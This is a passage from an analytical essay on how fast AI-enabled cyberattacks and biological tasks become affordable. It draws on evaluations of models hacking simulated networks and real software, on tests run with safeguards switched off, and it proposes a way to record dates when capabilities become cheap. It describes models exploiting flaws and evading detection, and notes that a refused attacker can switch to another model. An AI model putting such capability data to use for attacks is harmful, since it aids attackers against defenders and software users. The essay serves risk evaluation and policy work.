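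The cost is also unlikely to fall smoothly. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on contest mathematics, a $0.10 run matched the performance of a $1.00 run from about three months earlier. Existing models rarely become much cheaper, so most of a drop like this comes when a developer releases a new model. The task could become affordable on a $500 budget that day, well before or after the date that a yearly average predicts.

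## What do cost figures show about hazardous tasks in cyber security and biology?

Almost all published cost figures for hazardous tasks come from cyber security, where a model can do much of the work on a computer and a program can often confirm the result. They suggest that some jobs that would take an expert several days now cost a few hundred dollars or less in model use. But most of these figures come from test systems that nobody was defending. We also can't learn much from them about biology, where an attacker needs a laboratory as well as a model.

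### The expensive stages of an attack

An attack on a computer network has several stages, from studying the target to taking its data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger from AI is that it could make the most expensive stages cheap. For example, finding an unknown flaw in software can take an expert months, so complex attacks have mostly been limited to groups with a lot of money and skill.

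How much cheaper the whole attack becomes depends on which stages the model helps with. If those stages make up a share s of the original cost, and the model makes them k times cheaper, then

new cost / old cost = (1 − s) + s / k

If the model makes 90% of the work a hundred times cheaper, the attack costs about a ninth of what it did. If it does the same for only 10% of the work, the attacker saves about 10%, and even a free model would save hardly any more, because the stages that remain expensive limit the savings.

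Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks in four steps. First, they choose a "basket" of seven typical types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Second, they use records of real break-ins and interviews with experts to estimate which stages of each attack take the most time, effort and knowledge. Third, they test a model on tasks from those stages. Finally, they combine the results into a score for how much the model could reduce the cost of the attacks.

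Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early-2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and 6.25% at exploiting software flaws. They used these success rates, which are not measures of cost, to infer where costs might fall. The model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, a low limit by current standards.

The bottleneck seems to have moved since then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this 2026 model succeeded 91% of the time at finding and exploiting flaws, but 56% at avoiding detection. The two sets of challenges differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the newer model rarely fails at a skill the older one was bad at, so a 2025 list of bottlenecks would be a poor guide today.

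A model can change who can afford an attack without carrying out all of it. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* points out that a person can direct the operation and leave the hardest steps to the model. It gives the example of a software company with 50 employees. Expert attackers have mostly ignored such companies because richer targets were a better use of their time, and many companies have planned their security on the assumption that experts won't target them. If expert work becomes cheap, attackers can be less selective. The article gives no figures for how far this has gone.

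### The Last Ones and its successors

The AI Security Institute has tested AI models on whole attacks against simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, the model has to steal protected data from a small company's network. McFadyen and colleagues group the steps into nine milestones. They found no completions of the attack below 30 million tokens.

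AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave the first results for a much harder network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in.

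| Range | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
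| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts per model, small differences in this table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, one would lead by six to three or more about 37% of the time. The change from no successes to 12 out of 12 is far too large to be luck.

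AISI's accounts of The Last Ones give token budgets but no prices. At $1.20 per million tokens, the rate taken earlier from AISI's March tests, an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost $120. One success would cost about $400 if three in ten attempts succeeded, and $200 if six in ten did. An expert at $100 an hour would charge $2,000 for the same 20 hours.

These are rough estimates. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the $400 cost per success could really be between about $180 and $1,800. Mythos Preview may also have cost more per token than the models in the March tests. If it cost five times as much, a success would cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and the model would be little or no cheaper than the expert.

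Antipov (2026), *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The average run probably cost more. But all twelve runs succeeded, which shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 78%, so an attacker would pay for few failures or none. Even if the average run cost $100, one success would cost less than $130.

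AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so a member of the public couldn't simply buy the same result for $50. For this task, getting access to an unrestricted model is now a much bigger obstacle than paying for the tokens.

### How a range differs from a defended network

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Nobody is watching for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

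Detection could change the cost a lot. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack. Only 19% of attempts would get through all the steps unnoticed, so a success rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. At $120 per attempt, a success would cost up to about $2,000 instead of $400. The attacker would also need a new target after every failure, or at least a new way in. (Attempts that the defenders stop early cost less, so $2,000 is the upper end.)

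The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has published a measured one for a real network. But the example shows why the cost of an attack depends on how well the model avoids detection, even if the model never makes a technical mistake. Irregular notes that active defences change both the chance of a success and its cost.

Irregular has also tested models on real products. Its FrontierCyber tests require a model to break into current software and devices with their normal defences in place, without being told where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 of these challenges. It solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-skill exercises at least once, and 7 of 11 longer scenarios, so success on exercises is a poor predictor of success against real products.

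The nineteen successes are still serious because they included previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in current phones. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would have needed several days to find and exploit the database flaw. It reports that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws, so these dangers predate the newer model.

### The search for unknown flaws

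The figures from Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic also come from real software. Their $20,000 campaign was a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It cost about 400 times as much as the $50 run that found the most serious flaw. They also give costs for three other jobs.

| Job | Cost of model use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, including a serious flaw 27 years old |
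| Searching the video software FFmpeg, several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| Turning a known flaw in Linux into a working attack | Under $1,000 | Success in half a day |
| A harder case, which combined two known flaws | Under $2,000 | Success in under a day |

The $20,000 comes to a few hundred dollars per finding. That would be the relevant price for a defender who wants to repair as many flaws as possible, or for an attacker who can use any of them. An attacker who needs a flaw as serious as the worst one should expect to spend about the full $20,000, and we can't tell from a single campaign how often that would be enough.

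The two prices for working attacks also cover only attempts already known to have succeeded. Mythos Preview picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. Carlini and colleagues then chose two of the successes to describe. If failures cost no more than successes, the expected cost of getting one success, including failed attempts, would be less than twice the cost of a successful attempt. For attacks like these two, that is less than $2,000 and $4,000 respectively.

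Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee a working attack. The serious flaw in OpenBSD would let an attacker crash machines but not take them over. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach from another computer, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues don't publish the cost of these scans, but as an illustration, 3,000 scans at $20 each, like the runs on OpenBSD, would total $60,000. By the rule for tests without a success, one success would then cost at least about $20,000.

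Some defences work by making an attack tedious. They are much weaker against a model that can do the tedious steps quickly and cheaply, and they lose much of their value as the price of tokens falls. Other defences put up a hard barrier, which extra attempts don't wear down in the same way.

A better model can reduce the cost of a success far more than a price cut would. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice, at about $2,000 per success. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They don't give the cost, but if the number of runs was the same, each run would have had to cost about 90 times as much for the cost per success to stay at $2,000.

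The setup may also require less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and found a working attack the next morning. But they worked at an AI company and had colleagues' tools and unrestricted access to the model, so an ordinary amateur might not have done as well.

### Cost per success from one model to the next

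Developers seldom publish the cost per success in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Irregular named two partial exceptions in December 2025. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial on one benchmark, and an update to the card for GPT-5.2 included the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

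Irregular's public articles on later OpenAI models compare costs without giving dollar amounts. GPT-5.5 had a lower cost per success than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. A new model therefore doesn't always lower the average cost of hacking.

The average cost per success could hide a fall in the cost of individual tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. Suppose an older model solves one task for $100, and a newer one solves the same task for $50 and a harder one for $500. The average cost per success has risen from $100 to $275, although the original task now costs half as much. Outsiders would need the cost of each task to find out whether this has happened. The $224 and $965 that Irregular published for its two example challenges are among the few such figures available.

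Whether an attack is profitable also depends on the value of the target. At $965 per success, a criminal would profit on average from even fairly small thefts. Two benchmarks attach a value to each task. BountyBench uses the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws. In Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, models attack copies of 405 programs that held money on the Ethereum blockchain and were robbed between 2020 and 2025. Its main result is the amount of simulated money stolen.

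Such a comparison shows which attacks would be profitable for a thief. It's less useful for predicting what someone who wants to cause damage will do, because they don't need a profit and can attack anything they can afford to.

### What extra money buys attackers and defenders

Cheaper tokens also help defenders, who use the same models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared what extra spending buys attackers and defenders. They tested attack with 39 tasks from hacking competitions, and defence with 31 questions about two simulated incidents, which the model had to answer by searching security records. Each model tried every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues then recalculated the results as if the limit had been $0.80.

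| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit → full run | Defence score, $0.80 limit → full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 73.8% → 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that models get better at attack as spending rises, while defence depends more on choosing the right searches. Extra money lets an attacking model recover from false starts, but in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the model has already missed the important record. When they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20, its defence score rose by less than one point.

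The first two rows of the table support this conclusion, but GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern. It gained 6.9 points in defence and only 2.6 in attack, probably because it had already solved nearly all the attack tasks for less than $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Pro provides no useful evidence about attack, since its original limit there was only $0.75. So the evidence for a difference between attack and defence comes mainly from two models.

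Another weakness of the defence questions is that they have been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without seeing any of the records. GPT-5.5 got 54.9% of the points this way and Claude Opus 4.8 got 50%. Spending more can't improve an answer the model already remembers, so it might help more with a new incident. The cost figures also leave out the time analysts would need to review the model's work.

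Competition tasks are very cheap to solve. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved task for GPT-5.5, but they seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of tasks solved in an average round. If they hadn't, the average attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost $2.43, which is above the limit. Dividing by the successes in all three rounds gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5, $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $1.06 for Claude Opus 4.8.

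By this measure, the cheapest model was GPT-5.6 Sol, at about $0.14 per success, but it solved only 9.4% of the tasks because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts. A refusal costs almost nothing, so it barely raises the average cost per success. But a user whose task is always refused can't buy a success at any price, so any table of costs should list refusals separately.

Access also changed the result. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87.2% of the attack tasks after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two tests. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved almost as many tasks without refusing any, so for tasks at this level, an attacker refused by one provider can use another model for less than a dollar.

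Defenders have spent heavily on finding flaws in their own software. Anthropic's programme for protecting important software included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above in May.

Epoch AI points out that this increase may reflect the extra spending as much as the new model's ability. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. A fair test would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same code. Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview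 was a large advance in turning flaws into working attacks.

After finding a flaw, defenders still have to confirm it, repair it and get users to install the repair. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, the software's maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the team had found. Because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and defenders have to deal with all of them, cheap discovery can help attackers more until repairs catch up.

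Even a short delay between publishing a repair and releasing it to users can matter. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found a repair that developers had added to a program's public code 55 minutes before the test began. It had a working attack five hours after the repair appeared, but users didn't receive the repaired version for another four days. For defenders in this position, how quickly they can release an update matters more than the cost of the attack.

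### Biology

A person who wants to make something dangerous in a laboratory needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time. The model can give advice, but somebody has to carry out the work and find out whether it succeeded. These costs enter the formula in the same way as the cost of checking. If each attempt costs m on top of the model's bill, c, then

expected cost per success = (c + m) / p

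As an invented example, suppose the model's advice costs $5 per attempt, the laboratory work costs $5,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $50,050 on average. If the advice were free, that total would fall by only $50, or 0.1%. Whenever the laboratory cost, m, is much larger than the model cost, c, we can learn almost nothing about the cost of causing harm from the model cost alone.

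The model could still make the harm much cheaper by raising p. If its advice increased the success rate from 10% to 15%, the cost would fall to about $33,400. It might also lower m by helping people waste less material or by replacing a paid expert. These effects can't be measured by counting tokens, so researchers have to watch people work in a laboratory with and without a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The trial is better evidence about practical ability than a score on written questions, because someone can have the right instructions and still lack the skill to follow them.

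The models may have helped despite this result. If a trial splits 153 people evenly into two groups, and about half of those without a model succeed at a task, the success rate of the group with a model has to be roughly 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. A smaller benefit could easily go unnoticed, and in the example above a five-point improvement was enough to cut the cost by a third.

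The trial also tested novices using models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. Trained biologists might benefit more from a model because they already have the practical skills, or less because they need less advice. Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow and expensive, whereas a hacking test can be rerun in hours for perhaps $50 an attempt. Evidence about biology will therefore probably lag further behind current models than evidence about cyber security.

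## How could one record the date on which a hazardous capability becomes cheap?

Hacking tests are cheap enough to repeat whenever a new model comes out, so testers could keep a dated record of what each task costs. The record would show when a task first cost no more than a given budget, such as $1,000. That day is the task's crossing date for that budget, and it can move by a year or more depending on which costs the testers count.

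### The procedure

1. Choose a set of tasks and keep it private. Each task should stand in for one hazardous step, and some should be too hard for any current model. Decide what chance of success counts as having the capability, such as 50% or 90%.
2. Define a few actors, each with a budget of money, skill, time and access.
3. Run the tasks on each important new model at several token budgets. Rerun them on older models when prices fall or somebody publishes a better scaffold.
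4. Add the costs of setup and checking.
5. For each task and actor, record the first date on which the total is within the budget, together with the model, scaffold and prices behind it.

The budgets might be, for example, $1,000 for a lone amateur with a month to spare, $20,000 for two experienced criminals and $1 million for a state-backed team. Testers should choose the budgets before seeing any results and afterwards adjust them only for inflation. Irregular likewise suggests stopping a test at a cost that relevant attackers could afford, rather than after a fixed number of rounds, which is arbitrary.

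If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the required chance of success is q, the total is

total = setup + N × (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it), where N = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

Suppose setup costs $300, each attempt, including its check, costs $20, and p is 5%. A 50% chance of success then takes 14 attempts and costs $580, while a 90% chance takes 45 attempts and costs $1,200. The amateur with $1,000 can therefore already afford a 50% chance of success but not a 90% chance.

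Step 3 includes older models because the newest model isn't always the best at a given task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

A test measures only what a task costs at the time. If the task is too expensive to count as cheap in March but is cheap in September, it became cheap sometime between the two tests. Testers can narrow down the date by checking when the successful model and scaffold came out and looking up old prices. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar with archived price lists, counting every price change as a new observation.

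The cost is also uncertain. The earlier estimate of $400 per success on The Last Ones had a range of about $180 to $1,800, so we can't be confident that the task was within a $1,000 budget. A careful record would include the date when the best estimate fell below the budget and the later date when the whole range did.

Even a precise date is only the latest on which the capability could have become cheap, because someone with a better scaffold may have done the task for less earlier without telling anybody. Irregular recommends a buffer to allow for this. Testers who raised the alarm when a task still cost five times the budget would get 8 to 12 months' warning if costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found.

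### From $50,000 to $1,000

Suppose one success costs $50,000 in model use today. The cost has to fall 50-fold to reach $1,000. That takes 2.4 years if it falls 5-fold a year and 1.7 years if it falls 10-fold a year.

If the task also needs a $10,000 scaffold whose cost doesn't fall, someone who wants one success will never get it for $1,000, even if tokens become free. A group that wants 20 successes pays only $500 in setup for each, so its cost per success reaches $1,000 once the running cost of each falls to $500. But the group still needs $20,000 altogether, so the task is still beyond the amateur's budget.

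| Situation | Years to $1,000 per success, at 5-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No setup cost | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| $10,000 setup, one success | Never | Never |
| $10,000 setup, 20 successes | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Published scaffold that costs $200 to install | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| No setup cost, and a new model after six months cuts the cost a further tenfold | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the builder publishes the scaffold, the task becomes affordable in about two years instead of never. If the builder publishes it later than that, when the running cost is already low enough, the task becomes affordable on the day of publication. A forecast should therefore give one date that assumes the scaffold stays private and another that assumes it is published.

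The last row shows the effect of a single strong model. If costs normally fall by a factor of r each year, a one-off cut by a factor of j brings the crossing forward by ln j / ln r years, provided costs otherwise keep falling at the usual rate. A tenfold cut brings it forward by 1.4 years if costs normally fall 5-fold a year, and by one year if they fall 10-fold.

### When there is no trend to extend

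These forecasts need a starting cost, and a task that no model can do doesn't have one. This was the situation with Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6 Astra then solved it at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, at a median of $168. (The $50 run described earlier was the fastest, and unusually cheap.)

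Because every completed run succeeded, these medians are probably close to the expected cost per success. The model cost therefore went from unmeasurable to less than $1,000 with the release of one model. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

No yearly rate could have predicted this. Testers might get some warning by recording how far a model gets before it fails. AISI does this with The Last Ones, where Claude Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps when no model had yet completed them all. But partial progress is an uneven guide, because one hard step can stop models for months, and the next release may then get past it and every step after it.

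Because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the record should give the date as when the task became cheap for someone with unrestricted access. The date for an ordinary customer should stay blank until somebody has tested that. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model. Testers can use a rating like this to date a capability's arrival, but they also need cost figures to say who can afford it.

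### Which price to use

The simplest price to record is the provider's list price, although not every attacker would pay it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At their developers' advertised prices, the same number of tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it warns that real costs may differ.

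An attacker who doesn't want a provider to see the work has to rent or own hardware. Suppose a server with eight chips costs $24 an hour and one run takes ten hours. That run costs $240, about five times the $46 list price for GLM-5.2. If ten runs can share the server without slowing one another down, each costs $24. Renting hardware can therefore cost more than the list price for a few attempts but less for many.

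Subscriptions can be much cheaper than either. If a $200 monthly plan allows use that would cost $2,000 at list price, the cost crosses the threshold 12 to 17 months earlier, assuming prices fall at the usual rates. But a plan's limits may spread the attempts over several months, and the provider can change the limits or close the account. Recording a separate date for subscriptions makes sense, so that the end of a generous offer doesn't look like a loss of capability.

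Testers also have to choose whether to track the newest model or the cheapest one that can do the task. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another such comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A record of only the leading model's price would not have shown this 45-fold drop within five months, which is far faster than any of the yearly averages.

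That drop probably doesn't apply to harder tasks. Tasks that two models solve every time are easy for both, and on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. For each task, the record should use the cheapest model that reaches the required chance of success.

### How far open-weight models trail

A closed model's provider can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. The date on which an open-weight model first does a task cheaply is therefore more serious than the date on which a closed model first does, and defenders have the time between the two dates to prepare.

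Estimates of this lag usually compare the release dates of models with similar scores. AISI has measured it for hacking, and so has the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a later estimate for GLM-5.3 in *The Epoch Brief*, based on a cyber security index. Epoch AI has also estimated the lag for general capability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

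| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
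| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Most of the estimates fall between four and seven months. AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The longer estimate for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because it comes from an index that uses different tests. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the index's scores are based on only a few tests.

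An average lag doesn't show when a particular task will become cheap, but some dated examples are available. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, has now solved some too. However, a preliminary joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

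A release can also have two dates. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 into service on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. Anyone who needed to run the model privately had to wait for the parameters.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help, in an isolated test environment. Epoch AI published the result on 29 October 2026, so the model cost of this capability had fallen to about $1,000 by that date at the latest. The researchers couldn't do the same with the Chrome browser, which would need its own entry.

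Capabilities reach consumer hardware later still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. That finding is more than a year old and may not hold for attacks that take an agent many hours. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, so its results don't show what the model could do on a home computer.

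Using a home computer also makes time the limit. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt with a million output tokens takes about five and a half hours, and 100 attempts take 23 days. The electricity may cost very little, but the amateur in our example has only a month.

### Leaked and saturated tasks

If the tasks leak into training data, the recorded date will be too early. The longer lag on private benchmarks is consistent with such leakage, as are CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. That model scored 6 points lower than GPT-5.5 on a public set of software repairs but 36 points lower on CAISI's private programming test. The two tests cover different skills, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

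A private set of tasks can leak. Testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its provider, so testers need an agreement that the provider won't keep them or train on them. Testers can also reserve some tasks of similar difficulty for occasional use. If a new model does much better on the old tasks than on the reserved ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

A task is saturated when every new model solves it. It no longer shows which model is more capable, but it can still show what the capability costs. Both of the latest OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, yet the median cost fell from $429 to $168. Testers should keep a saturated task in the set until the cost of solving it has fallen below the smallest budget. They also need to add harder tasks so that they have a record of the next capability before it becomes cheap.

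### Models that disappear

When a provider withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can rerun it with a new scaffold, so testers should save the token counts, prices and full record of each run while it is still available. An open-weight model is a useful fixed reference because testers can run the same copy years later and see how much a better scaffold alone has reduced the cost.

A task may also become expensive again if the only model that could do it for $1,000 goes off sale, or if its provider blocks that kind of request. The record should keep the original date and add the date on which the cheap method stopped being available. An open-weight model will usually have no second date, although the price of renting hardware can still rise.

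### The cost of keeping the record

Testing is cheapest when models succeed. Ruling out a given budget takes about three times that amount in failed attempts, as explained earlier. With 20 tasks and five models, if every model fails every task, testing the $1,000, $20,000 and $1 million budgets would cost about $300,000, $6 million and $300 million, respectively.

Running the full set of tasks at every release is practical only at the smallest budget. At larger budgets, testers could run a few tasks chosen for the harm they represent, which fits Irregular's advice to spend on testing in proportion to the possible damage. They could also stop testing a task at a given budget once they have enough successes to show that it is affordable. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at large token budgets from cheaper runs. These forecasts could help testers decide which tasks get a full test,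 but they shouldn't count as crossings.

### A price list for attackers

Attackers could use a complete public record to learn which hazardous tasks had become affordable, and with which model and scaffold. That could save them much of the setup cost that had kept the tasks out of reach. Keeping everything secret also causes problems. Irregular points out that knowing what an attack costs helps defenders decide what to protect first, and outsiders can't check a date if they can't see any of the evidence.

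I think the best compromise is to publish the method, broad categories of task, and the date each category first came within each budget. Testers would share the tasks, scaffolds and exact combinations only with governments, the developers concerned and an independent auditor. They could delay publication while defenders make repairs. For biology, the categories might need to be especially broad, because naming the step that has become cheap could reveal which obstacle remains.

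### What to report

Some of the necessary figures are already public. AISI has published the cost of runs on its simulated networks, the cost per task for a few pairs of models, and success rates at several token budgets. The system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 contain some cost figures for hacking tests. CAISI's results table for GLM-5.2 gives scores and margins of error on nine benchmarks, but no costs. Gundlach and colleagues call on evaluators to publish the price of their tests, because readers otherwise can't tell a technical improvement from heavier spending.

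To find a crossing date, an outsider would need the following for each task:

- the number of attempts and successes, with refusals counted separately
- the cost of all attempts, including failures, with token counts of each type and the date of the prices
- the hours, skill and money that went into setup, including designs that failed
- the cost of checking the results
- the kind of access the testers had, and which safeguards were on
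- for an unsolved task, the amount spent before giving up

Setup labour is probably the largest gap. None of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had reported it, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards from token counts or old price lists. Testers would have to write down their hours as they work.
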